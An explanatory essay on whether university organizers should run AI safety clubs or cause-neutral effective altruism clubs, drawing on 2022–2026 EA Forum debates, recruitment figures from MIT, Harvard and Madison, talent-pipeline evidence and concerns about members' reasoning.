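# Should university organizers run AI safety groups or cause-neutral effective altruism groups?

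## The two kinds of student group and how the choice arose

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Students run EA clubs at universities around the world; Michael Chen's *AI safety university groups* (2022) counts more than 80. AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In 2022 some student organizers, many of them already active in EA, began founding clubs devoted only to AI safety. Others stayed with general EA clubs, which don't commit to a view on which of the world's problems matters most. Through 2022 and 2023 organizers argued over which kind of club was the better use of their time, mostly on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

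### What an EA club does

A newcomer usually enters an EA club through an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course of about two months. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a resignation post by a president of Columbia University's EA club, describes the course there. The course opened with how much good a person's money and time can do and how widely charities differ in what they achieve. It then covered empathy for animals and, in the fourth week, existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. The next topics were longtermism (the view that people not yet born should weigh heavily in today's decisions) and AI. In the last two weeks students discussed their own views and looked for ways to act on them. The president was mocking the course and admits to exaggerating, but there is little reason to doubt the order of the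 topics.

Students who want more after the fellowship get one-to-one conversations with organizers, career advice, retreats lasting several days, and conferences. Just three months after first getting involved, the future Columbia president flew to San Francisco for a conference, had about thirty one-to-one meetings there, and then went to a retreat. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advises and funds the clubs and recruits the people who run them. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who later led Stanford's EA club, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within the movement, that he used to skip the club's Sunday meetings because the conversation moved too fast for him. In 2019 CEA invited him to a retreat for group organizers, where he learned that it gave grants for community building, the movement's term for finding people interested in a set of ideas, teaching them and keeping them connected.

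EA clubs are usually cause-neutral, which means they teach students how to compare causes without committing them to one. A cause is a problem one might work on, such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics, and EA organizers call comparing them cause prioritization. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, took the cause-neutral view in a comment under the Columbia post, where he wanted EA to centre on the question of how to do the most good and to keep considering several answers. Neutrality in this sense is a rule about where the inquiry starts, so an organizer can be sure that AI is the most pressing problem and still run a cause-neutral club, as long as members who choose malaria have the same standing as those who choose AI.

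By 2022 many organizers had chosen to focus on AI. They reasoned that a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent every later generation from existing, so anyone who gives weight to future people will put existential risks near the top of their priorities. Among those risks, AI looked both large and neglected. Chen argued that systems trained to maximize an objective often find undesirable ways of doing it, and that a method that keeps a simple model safe may fail on a more capable one. Chen also wrote that leading companies were building ever more general systems and investing little in making them safe. Most students, even those interested in AI, had never heard of the problem, so an obvious step for campus organizers was to teach them about it.

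Part of the reason was historical. MacAskill pointed out in the same comment that global health and farm animal welfare had their own movements outside EA, while AI safety was "more homegrown". Its supporters overlapped heavily with EA and the neighbouring rationalist community, so EA clubs were a natural place for students to encounter it. The Columbia president suspected that social pressure also helped persuade people.

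### What an AI safety club does

An AI safety group is a student club whose name, programme and aim centre on reducing risks from advanced AI. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), whose mission statement is typical, aims to raise awareness of "potentially-existential risks" from advanced AI and to help people at MIT address them through learning, research and debate. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it.

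The early clubs' main course was AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), which grew out of a reading list. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote the first version of that list in January 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Groups of four to six students met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. Participants needed no background in computer science, and they began with an introduction to machine learning and the case for existential risk from AGI. Later weeks covered research approaches, including reward modelling, in which a system learns what people want from their judgements, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. The course ended with material on careers.

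The format is close to that of the EA fellowship, and it has lasted. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page still offers an eight-week reading group as the main way into the club, with more on AI policy and on empirical evidence of misalignment than the original had. Students in such a course never have to weigh AI against other causes, such as malaria. That comparison takes up most of an EA fellowship, but here the organizers have made it before the first meeting.

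### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The best-known of the new clubs was the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), which has since changed its name. Alexander Davies founded it as an undergraduate in spring 2022. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had started machine learning research, come across the argument that increasingly powerful systems might endanger humanity, and wanted the "intellectual community around AI safety research" that he had lacked.

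For a full semester before HAIST started, organizers at Harvard did outreach on existential risk in general. They handed out copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject, ran reading groups and held weekly dinners. The founders then individually emailed the people they knew to be interested in AI safety and followed up with each of them. Nearly everyone joined. Davies credited the earlier outreach with a big share of the club's success. HAIST's first months are therefore a poor test of whether an AI safety club can replace broader groups, since the broader outreach had found its members.

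HAIST admitted people by a rough filter, "considering career in alignment", and advised other founders to keep a similar standard even if it left them with five members. The team met over dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30. Instead of doing homework, members spent about half of each meeting reading in silence, often from printed copies, and then discussed what they had read, such as work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) or on getting a model to report what it knows. This made it easier to attend and meant that everyone had done the reading. Davies doubted that it would have worked without a few core members who already knew the field. After three months the team had a little over 15 active members. Almost all of them were seriously considering careers in AI safety, as expected given the filter.

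The founders knew that Harvard already had EA outreach, but argued that a separate club would have a more focused mission and a different pitch, and could include people whose motives had nothing to do with altruism. They wanted students to see AI safety as an interesting technical problem as well as an important one, so the website and meetings focused on research, with little general talk of existential risk.

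At MIT, Chen's list from June 2022 already included an "AI Safety at MIT" alongside the EA club. MAIA formed that autumn. Harvard and MIT students had been reading alignment papers together in a group of about 15, and over three months the organizers turned it into two large clubs with a shared introductory course. They extended AGISF to ten weekly two-hour meetings so that students could do all the reading during the sessions. Jeyapragasan, who had left Stanford by then, helped set up both MAIA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* describes as the parent organization of the clubs at MIT and Harvard.

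### The argument, February 2022 to August 2023

The first notable post in the debate was George Stiffman's *University community building seems like the wrong model for AI safety*, published on 26 February 2022. Stiffman, who had co-led the EA club at the University of Southern California, opposed campus AI safety clubs but did not favour EA clubs either. He reported that many organizers were considering focusing their groups heavily on AI safety. He thought it a mistake to build a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members would find jobs, and cited recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, that had drawn a hundred applicants for each place. He suggested that organizers who cared about AI consider leaving their clubs and recruiting for the field directly. In the discussion under the post, people suggested sending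 students to a central course such as AGISF and holding skills workshops across several universities, which would take far less organizer time than running a club.

An organizer from Georgia Tech replied that good jobs in ordinary AI are also hard to get, yet university AI clubs do well. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a club can survive a poor job market. Stiffman's critics needed to show more than that, because his main complaint was about wasted effort.

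Chen published his post on 30 June 2022 under the username "mic", according to the dated list in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*. Davies announced HAIST on the EA Forum the same day. Chen described AI safety groups as promising and fairly easy to start. He knew of only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, though he later counted about 30 for November 2022. Organizers at Stanford and elsewhere published more posts that year, including one, listed in EA Forum's *University groups*, proposing that AI safety clubs imitate career development clubs.

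The situation changed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of EA's largest donors. Within weeks OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a common topic of conversation. In June 2023 Rob Gledhill of CEA's groups team wrote in *Why EA Community building* (2023) that he kept hearing from people who were unsure whether EA work was still right for them now that AI safety was so prominent. He thought it was for a significant number of them, and he also welcomed the AI safety groups.

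Gledhill's post was part of a planned fortnight of public discussion about EA strategy. The two clearest statements in the debate came on 26 June 2023, two days after the fortnight officially ended. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023; CB stands for community building), Jeyapragasan drew on his year in Boston to argue for putting more effort into AI safety groups. Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's support for university groups, then published a companion piece, listed in the EA Forum's *EA Strategy Fortnight* index as *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* She had first written it for a meeting of organizers. Because Jeyapragasan's post leaned towards AI safety groups, she stressed the reasons an organizer might not want to run one. The Columbia resignation in August widened the argument from where to find talent to how EA clubs were affecting their members'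 judgement.

### Name, content and aim

Much of this debate treated three separate choices as one: what to call a club, what to teach in it, and what it is for. Chen, who promoted AI safety groups, counted EA clubs with significant AI safety activities as AI safety groups. He noted that "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to AI to the average computer science student, so a separate name helps with marketing, but he did not think the name mattered much overall. He thought it mattered more whether a group ran the course.

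At his own university, Georgia Tech, for example, the EA club ran the AI safety course AGISF for 33 people from February to April 2022. About 30 of them had never been involved with the club, and for most of those 30 it was, in practice, an AI safety group. The organizers were soon considering a spin-off, and according to Georgia Tech, Gaurav Sett founded a separate AI safety group that same year. An EA club can therefore run an AI safety programme, at least for a while, and an organizer who wants to teach AI safety doesn't have to start by founding a new group.

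The reverse case is an AI safety club run by committed effective altruists. Jeyapragasan expected this and wanted something close to it. He thought it useful for organizers to be strongly motivated to reduce existential risk as far as possible, since he doubted that a club would otherwise set its priorities well. Members would still compare options, such as technical research and policy, but only within AI. One way to classify such a club is by what happens to a member who concludes, after a term of reading, that engineered pandemics are a greater danger than AI. She would stay in a cause-neutral club, where the organizers would look for ways to help her, but she would have good reason to leave an AI safety club, no matter how many of its organizers shared her way of thinking.

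By that test, some EA clubs are less neutral than their name suggests. A club can use the standard EA syllabus while its organizers measure success by the number of AI safety researchers it produces. McCurdy thought it generally bad to build an EA group to steer people into particular careers, and the Columbia president accused himself of something similar. An AI safety club's publicity can also differ from its purpose. Chen advised organizers to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity to appear more mainstream, although existential risk was the reason for running the course.

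Some universities, including Harvard and MIT, have had both kinds of club, so nobody there had to choose which should exist. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon told Jeyapragasan that few people there attended both AI safety and EA events. McCurdy hoped the five to fifteen strongest universities for AI would have both a well-staffed AI safety group with ties to professors and an EA group where people could keep working on which problem to put first. She also knew that one kind of club can displace another, as EA clubs did with almost all the campus groups of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

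### Where one more organizer should go

The two posts of June 2023 address a narrower question than their titles suggest. Jeyapragasan assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good, and McCurdy wrote for people who find that plausible. Neither tried to convince people who doubt it, and such people have little reason to found an AI safety club. Jeyapragasan concluded that "on the margin" he would direct more resources to AI safety groups while EA work continued "to some extent", and he did not want EA clubs to close. One commenter objected to committing all resources to a speculative cause, and another replied that nobody had proposed that. A third worried that the post set up a false dichotomy.

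McCurdy's continuum describes the choice better. An organizer with ten hours a week can spend all of them on an EA fellowship, run AGISF inside the EA club, or help a friend start a separate group while keeping the EA mailing list going. The dispute is over where the next organizer's hours do the most good, given the groups a university already has.

Jeyapragasan and McCurdy were answering slightly different questions. Jeyapragasan limited his claim to "people able to do either well". McCurdy put personal fit first on her list of considerations because she thought many good EA organizers would be worse at running an AI safety group, which requires real knowledge of the subject and some credibility with academics. She suggested that an excellent EA club might send more people into AI safety than a mediocre AI safety club would. Her points are compatible with Jeyapragasan's claim about organizers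 who could run either kind of group well.

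## Which kind of group recruits more people able to do AI safety work

For an organizer who could run either kind of group well, Jeyapragasan's case for the AI safety group is mostly about recruitment. It requires that AI safety publicity draw more applicants than EA publicity, and that those applicants be better suited to the work. A fair number of them must then go on to do AI safety work that they would not have done without the group, and there must be more of these people than the same organizer could have produced by running an EA club. The evidence about applicants is fairly good, at least for a few universities. The evidence about what they did next is much weaker, partly because most of the groups were only about a year old when the argument took place.

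### Applicants at MIT and Harvard

In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, for similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students in the AI safety programmes had excelled in international contests, such as the science olympiads, or done significant research, compared with very few in the EA programmes. He thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios.

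Comparing two clubs at one university addresses the worry that AI safety groups look good only because they are at universities with many gifted programmers. But Jeyapragasan gave a ratio without the counts, and applying commits a student to very little. His measure of ability also favours the AI safety group. Olympiad results are a reasonable sign that someone could do technical research, but they wouldn't identify a future civil servant who might be good at AI policy, and an EA fellowship may attract more such people.

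*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* gives figures for the two clubs in autumn 2022. More than 230 people applied to the introductory course and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending near the end of term, a little under half of those who enrolled and a quarter of those who applied. They included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs. Dropout was much worse at MIT, which the organizers suspected was due to the late start, the lack of an office and a local dislike of reading groups. Two smaller courses on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. The clubs also held two retreats for 85 people in total, but that figure includes facilitators, mentors and guests from AI companies, so it isn't a count of recruits.

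This work took over a dozen organizers more than ten hours a week each, or at least 120 hours a week in total, and several worked close to full time. All but one of the reading-group facilitators had done research on their group's topic. The organizers acknowledged that smaller groups would not have this capacity. They gave no matching figures for the EA clubs, so nobody can compare the two kinds of group on recruits per organizer-hour, the number an undecided organizer would most want.

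### The technical pitch

The organizers attributed much of the turnout to how they advertised. They posted on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. Like HAIST from its start, they emphasized the technical interest of alignment over the ethical case for it, so that students could join without first accepting EA's view of ethics. Jeyapragasan suggested, based on anecdotes, that a large portion of the people already working full time on existential risk from AI are not mainly motivated by concern for all people and future generations.

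Feedback from the course fits this. Many participants liked the recent work on interpretability best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out. The organizers planned to move technical material earlier in the course.

The AI safety programmes at MIT differed from the EA programmes in their pitch as well as their name, which makes the MIT ratio harder to interpret. Some of the fivefold gap may come from targeting the right courses with well-written messages, which an EA club could also do. This approach may also recruit very capable students who have no particular reason to prefer safety work to any other job in AI. An organizer of a new AI safety group at the University of Southern California commented that students there had preferred the coding assignments, and that many members still did not accept that AI poses an existential risk this century.

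### The comparison at Madison

Numbers from outside the best-known groups are rare, but the EA club at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has some. During 2022–23 it set up four specialist clubs, covering AI safety, biosecurity, animal advocacy and existential risks in general. Its organizers then found that 5 of 57 applicants to the EA fellowship had made clear plans for a high-impact career, compared with 9 of 61 applicants to the new clubs.

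The shares are 8.8% for the EA fellowship and 14.8% for the specialist clubs, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is √(0.088 × 0.912 / 57 + 0.148 × 0.852 / 61), or about 5.9 points. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 5.6 points in favour of the EA fellowship to 17.5 points in favour of the specialist clubs, so the new clubs may have done much better or somewhat worse. The people who had set up the clubs also decided what counted as a clear plan, and the 61 applicants were spread over several causes, so even a large gap would have been weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

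The AI safety club had three committed organizers, all from the EA club. Its course drew 21 applicants and the EA fellowship drew 57, so the club did not repeat MIT's fivefold ratio, although it was new and the EA club was established. About 14 people finished the course, and five of them joined the organizing team. The organizers estimated that four had made clear plans to work on AI safety. That is 19% of applicants, which is higher than the fellowship's rate, but the two rates would have been about the same if two of the four had decided otherwise. Nobody apart from the club's organizers had yet contributed to safety research or found a job in it.

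The Madison organizers thought the main benefit of a second club came from the university's rules. Every registered club gets a table at the student fair and one email to the whole student body, and those two channels had brought in half of the EA club's fellowship applications. A second club brought another table and another email, whatever its topic. This is a good argument for starting an AI safety club alongside a working EA club, but not for replacing the EA club, since the replacement would still get only one table and one email.

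### What would have happened anyway

Critics can attribute the Harvard and MIT results to the universities' elite status, unusual resources and earlier EA outreach. The objection about outreach is strong for HAIST's first members, whom the founders already knew, but weaker for the 230 applicants of autumn 2022, since by then the groups were advertising across whole departments. But many of the organizers had also come from EA clubs. Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's EA club, and all three leaders of Madison's AI safety club came from the EA club there. McCurdy argued that this gives anyone who wants careful thinkers in charge of AI safety groups a reason to keep EA groups going. Jeyapragasan conceded that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to AI through EA and would not have started in an AI safety group.

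Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts for CEA in 2023. Most respondents agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, but they were unsure about the top 100. CEA staff chose the 54 people invited, and only 19 replied.

It is also hard to know how much difference a group made to the people it recruited. Someone who signs up for an eight-week alignment course is already interested, and by 2023 AI risk was in the newspapers. Jeyapragasan accepted that this coverage might make outreach much less useful than it had been half a year earlier. An EA club has probably made more difference to a student who joins to talk about malaria and leaves wanting to work on AI. An EA club could therefore produce fewer safety researchers than an AI safety club but more who would not otherwise have entered the field, though nobody in the debate had data that could settle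 this.

### The track record of EA groups

Supporters of EA groups answer that EA groups have been tested for longer. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill cited a 2020 survey in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. The figure appears to come from a survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds both EA and AI safety work. Its staff read people's accounts of what had increased their positive impact and counted how many mentioned each influence, giving passing and decisive mentions equal weight.

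Eli Rose's survey received at most 217 answers to any question. He and his colleagues had invited people whose careers they thought especially promising, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work. When respondents answered in their own words, local groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When the survey gave them a list of 34 influences, local groups came fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. These rankings give more weight to the people whose careers Open Philanthropy valued most highly. Rose cautioned that the survey mostly recorded success stories and would miss people whom a group had put off.

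Respondents were mostly describing university EA clubs. Open Philanthropy counted 66 groups, only a few of them devoted to a single topic, and credited university groups with 64% to 76% of the impact people attributed to groups of any kind. Groups at four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, accounted for 44% to 53%, so the complaint that AI safety groups have proved themselves only at elite universities also applies to much of the EA record. Some respondents had also founded or run the group they praised. Rose thought most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, before the new AI safety clubs existed. The survey therefore shows that EA clubs could launch such careers, but not that they did it better than AI safety clubs.

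A second figure often quoted in support of EA groups has less to do with AI. Willem Sleegers and David Moss of the research organization Rethink Priorities found in the *EA Survey 2022* that 36.8% of respondents considered an EA group important for getting involved in EA. Respondents could choose several factors, and the question was about joining the movement, so the figure is not a recruitment rate for AI safety. McCurdy (2024) used it fairly in *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk at an EA conference in Boston, to defend EA groups in general. She also named former EA organizers who went on to important jobs, including Ryan Kidd, who leads the AI safety research programme MATS, but she did not say how many organizers she had to choose from.

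### Who runs the group

The choice also depends on the organizer. McCurdy thought that a good EA organizer may make a poor AI safety organizer. He thought a real interest in machine learning mattered, and that caring about impact does not automatically produce one. The experience at Harvard and MIT supports his point about fit, since the facilitators there were mostly doctoral students, and a group without such people will run a weaker course. But an organizer can learn the subject or run a group focused on governance. Much of the work, such as collecting email addresses and getting things out on time, requires no knowledge of AI. An organizer who stays with the EA club may also meet someone there who would be better at starting the AI safety group.

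Jeyapragasan saw the higher bar for running an AI safety group as an advantage, because having to learn the subject filters organizers in a way that EA organizing doesn't and leaves them better prepared to move into research. Gledhill thought both kinds of group need excellent organizers, and worried that if all the best ones chose the same kind, the other would become irrelevant or disappear.

### Whether there are jobs for the recruits

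Stiffman's figure of a hundred applicants for each research post doesn't quite support his claim that fewer than 1% of a club's members would find jobs. People apply for several posts, so the share who eventually find one can be much higher than the share hired in any one round. Stiffman also noted that most applicants were badly underqualified and that employers would probably have hired more people if more had been good enough. A commenter blamed the weak applications on vague job advertisements, which listed hardly any firm requirements. Either way, the field was short of qualified people in 2022, which is a reason to train students well. The Harvard and MIT groups admitted that they had spent too much of their first big term on beginners and too little on engineering skills and advanced reading.

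More recent evidence suggests that the shortage depends heavily on the role. Clay (2025) argued in *AI Safety’s Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that nearly all entry programmes train researchers, although the field has a greater need for people in other roles. Clay relied partly on Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, in which 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders ranked leadership, policy expertise and media skills near the top of the skills needed. They were answering for EA as a whole, so the survey is only indirect evidence about AI safety. A commenter with long hiring experience disagreed with part of Clay's argument, saying he could train a technical person to manage people but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities.

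The fullest review is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which draws on about three years of posts about hiring. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should complete one in 2026. Employers struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise them, and also lack research managers and senior operations staff. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide are AI safety grantmakers. Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Hiring itself may be part of the problem. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls it "an employment marketplace failure" when skilled people who want to work cannot find a match.

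This is a problem for both kinds of group, since neither can turn an undergraduate into a senior researcher. An AI safety group that recruits from advanced computer science courses sends most of its members towards the most crowded route into the field. The best argument in its favor is that it also reaches older people. Jeyapragasan found graduate students and professors much more willing to engage with AI safety groups than with EA ones. Justen and colleagues asked which kinds of people the field most needed more of, and academics in machine learning and promising doctoral students ranked just behind information security experts.

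EA clubs might in principle supply the missing generalists. But in the 2026 review, someone who came from EA community building described the path from there to useful work in AI safety field-building as "long and bumpy", because the job requires detailed knowledge of the field and its people. Organizers of AI safety clubs already have some of that knowledge and get practice running things, but most of them want to be researchers. If more of them chose field-building instead, organizers could be the most useful recruits from many AI safety clubs.

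### Whether recruits end up making AI more powerful

The other objection to the aim is that a club may train people who then do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The shortage of safety jobs makes this more likely. Commenters on Jeyapragasan's post knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes and then taken capabilities jobs because they couldn't get, or didn't want, the safety jobs on offer. Other commenters had heard MATS participants joke about having to take capabilities jobs.

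Jeyapragasan accepted that past writing and outreach about alignment had helped to speed up AI, possibly by more than it had helped safety. He still thought outreach was worthwhile. His intuition was that it could produce more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and still be beneficial, because so many people were rushing into AI anyway. A commenter argued that if the world has about 20 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, adding one safety researcher increases the safety field by a percentage 20 times as large as adding one capabilities researcher increases the capabilities field. By that reasoning, a group would worsen the overall balance only if it produced more than 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

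One commenter guessed that groups produce between 10 and 50 safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, with 20 as the best single estimate, and added, "I don't really trust my numbers though". Another said they would be surprised if the ratio were that favourable, and pointed out that most of the effect would come years after students joined. All these ratios are guesses, but the first commenter's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without crossing Jeyapragasan's threshold of ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. The threshold is more doubtful because it treats researchers as interchangeable. That assumption is least safe for the olympiad medallists a club might attract, since one of them at a leading AI company could matter more than many average researchers.

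## How each kind of group affects members' reasoning and the identity of effective altruism

An organizer might prefer an EA club because of how its members learn to think, even if an AI safety club recruits more people. The EA community calls this "epistemics", meaning how well people form beliefs and how they treat evidence, disagreement and deference. Some organizers also worried that if AI safety took over EA's clubs and conferences, EA might stop being a place where people ask which problem matters most.

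### Careful thinking in the two kinds of club

McCurdy argued in June 2023 that EA clubs have a decent record of finding people who think very carefully about problems, and that good epistemics come less naturally to AI safety clubs. She didn't think EA clubs were superb at this, which made her more worried about AI safety clubs. If clubs with careful comparison built into their curriculum still fall short, clubs without it will probably do worse.

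Jeyapragasan conceded part of this in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*. The AI safety groups he knew had emphasized truth-seeking less, and he found it "slightly unnatural" to bring it in. But he thought it was easy to justify, since AI is confusing and researchers get little feedback on whether their work helps. He also argued that members of an AI safety club need most of the skills that EA clubs teach, because they still have to set priorities within AI and change course when an approach isn't working. He had the impression, with low confidence, that the most involved students were asking how to reduce existential risk as much as possible, not just looking for the most interesting puzzle.

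He is probably right about the skills. But they won't help a student find out that AI safety was the wrong choice unless she also compares it with other causes, or at least reads people who think the risk is overblown. An EA group has the advantage only if its members make that comparison.

### How members came to agree at Columbia

Dave Banerjee, the departing president of Columbia's EA club, thought few members chose a cause through their own reasoning. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), he wrote that almost every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, whether or not they had a background in AI. Most of the exceptions had been committed to animal welfare or trained in biology before they found EA. He accepted that everyone has to defer to others on much of this, but thought few members would admit to deferring in a movement that values working out one's own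 priorities.

Banerjee thought the order of topics in the fellowship contributed. Students who were drawn to the early weeks on charities and animals but unconvinced by the later ones on existential risk and AI might conclude that EA had no place for them. Those who liked the later weeks stayed, so the club gradually filled with people who agreed. This can happen without facilitators changing anyone's mind, and Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating how much they did.

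Retreats added to the pressure. A newcomer spends several days among confident people discussing unfamiliar ideas, with no time to look up the counterarguments. Banerjee came home from his first retreat prioritizing AI safety and started to doubt that choice only several months later. He noticed that people in EA now asked for his reasons only when he disagreed with them.

Commenters also discussed organizers' pay, quoting Open Philanthropy's rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates working full time, and proportionately less for part-timers. Most worked 15 hours a week or less. Assuming a 40-hour full-time week, 15 hours would pay about $17,000 to $30,000 a year. Banerjee called his own pay outrageous and said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. One commenter worried that organizers who expect more funding for promoting AI safety may gradually come to believe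 in it, because promoting something they doubt is uncomfortable. Another former organizer was sure they could get CEA money by pretending to prioritize AI safety, but never tried.

The most convincing evidence in the post is Banerjee's account of his own actions. At the end of a fellowship, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. He steered the two who chose AI safety towards conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, but did not follow up with the other three.

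A commenter correctly replied that two in five is not very strong evidence of groupthink. With a sample of five, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. But the share matters less than how the president then spent his time. If a president spends time only on the members who choose AI, they will soon make up most of the active members, even if the discussions were perfectly open.

Other commenters disputed Banerjee's view that something had probably gone wrong if a student without a background in AI came to prioritize it. One asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can put climate change first. By that standard, most students could not have a top priority. A better test, also proposed in the comments, is whether a student can explain her reasons in her own words instead of repeating phrases she has heard.

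McCurdy, whom CEA (2023) lists as leader of its university groups team, replied that CEA already looked for this. Its interviewers raised counterarguments with prospective organizers, and one of the most common reasons for rejecting a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions, though she had often felt out of place at her first few. CEA had made its stipends opt-in and was considering dropping them. These measures are sensible, but an organizer who understands every argument can still give all her attention to the members who choose AI.

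It is unclear how common the problem was. Banerjee knew other clubs mainly through conversations with organizers at selective American universities. One commenter had left another university's club after an almost identical experience. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group ran no introductory fellowship and paid nobody, had seen none of it. MacAskill, who said he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, suggested that local groups might be prone to the problem because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

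### Candour about the aim

Banerjee's criticism is an argument against EA clubs as well as for them. Students who join an AI safety club know what the organizers believe and can take that into account. That is harder in a club that advertises an open question and then encourages only one answer. A commenter asked whether it is bad for AI to dominate EA if AI really is where people can do the most good. It may not be a bad way to allocate money and effort, but a club that promises to help students work out their own priorities should do that even if its organizers have the right answer.

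AI safety clubs have these problems too, since they also hold retreats. One commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran intensive workshops on reasoning. Its staff deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people receptive, but in the commenter's experience they taught only ways of thinking, even though many of them were convinced that existential risk was urgent. An EA club could do the same at its retreats, but this would be much harder for an AI safety club, whose retreats are about a particular risk.

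### A separate movement for AI safety

MacAskill thought the best way to keep EA an open question was probably to give AI safety a movement of its own. He feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA", which he thought would be a major loss, even though he wanted far more resources for AI safety. EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI risk stopped being neglected, or if the case for working on it proved wrong in important ways. Freeman (2022), in *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)*, had already urged people to present EA as a question before an expected wave of publicity.

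One commenter took the proposal to mean AI safety conferences, university groups and local meetups that would overlap heavily with EA at first and then drift away from it. A supporter of broad EA objected that people who come to AI safety through EA principles belong in EA, and that EA's early attention to AI counts in favour of those principles. This commenter was happy for people with other motives to build their own groups, but thought that moving EA's scarce money and organizers elsewhere was a backwards way to protect it. Another feared that separation would make each side less intellectually diverse, because people with different priorities still talked to each other at EA events.

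In September 2023, Tom Barnes suggested in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that EA and AI safety should grow into new areas instead of into each other. In the same discussion, Michael Plant compared EA to a university, where people learn what their options are and then leave to pursue one, while new students keep arriving. On this view, a member who moves to an AI safety group is a success for EA and doesn't need to keep attending its events. David Manheim observed that many AI safety people in EA had never accepted cause neutrality. Geoffrey Miller wanted more overlap between the two, partly because AI safety researchers had written very little about what advanced AI would mean for animals.

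A commenter in Barnes's thread, "lilly", pointed out that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, while worldwide development assistance for health was nearly $70 billion. People who care about global health therefore have plenty of other places to go if EA stops feeling like theirs. Even if nobody plans a separation, the global health people may leave and the AI people may keep the EA name.

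### Hedging and crowding out

Several people defended EA clubs as a hedge. The commenter titotal asked whether EA would be over if it committed too heavily to AI and the case for doing so turned out to be overblown. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill predicted that people will be glad to have a network that cares about EA ideas if the risks from AI don't appear in the form most EAs expect. McCurdy added that someone may yet identify an important problem that nobody is working on.

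This is a good reason to have some EA clubs, though it doesn't show that every university needs one. Their value as a hedge also depends on members being willing and able to change direction. A club like the one Banerjee described, where nearly all the engaged members have chosen AI and few have compared it with anything else, is a poor hedge even if it is called an EA club.

Crowding out matters for the same reason. McCurdy pointed out that EA clubs have displaced other campus groups, and an AI safety club could plausibly do the same to an EA club. If the small overlap in membership at Carnegie Mellon is typical, the two may not compete much for members, but they do compete for organizers. Madison's EA club avoided this problem by having 14 organizers, five of whom gave it well over ten hours a week, and it reported that the new clubs hadn't damaged its social life. A club with two organizers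 would probably have to choose between running an EA group and an AI safety group.

### Reputation after FTX

Jeyapragasan thought the scandals around EA had made its name worse for recruiting, while AI safety was attracting favourable attention. But the FTX collapse affected students at top universities much less than he had expected. Most saw it as an example of cryptocurrency being crazy or fake, and he cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX. So on his account, reputation was a fairly weak reason for students to prefer the AI safety name in 2023.

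He had a stronger point about spending. Rented offices and salaries for student organizers look odd in a club that presents itself as altruistic, but may attract less notice in a technical one. One former Columbia student, by then a donor, said the EA club's spending had basically destroyed its credibility. A new name might prevent that reaction, but it wouldn't change how pay affects organizers' beliefs.

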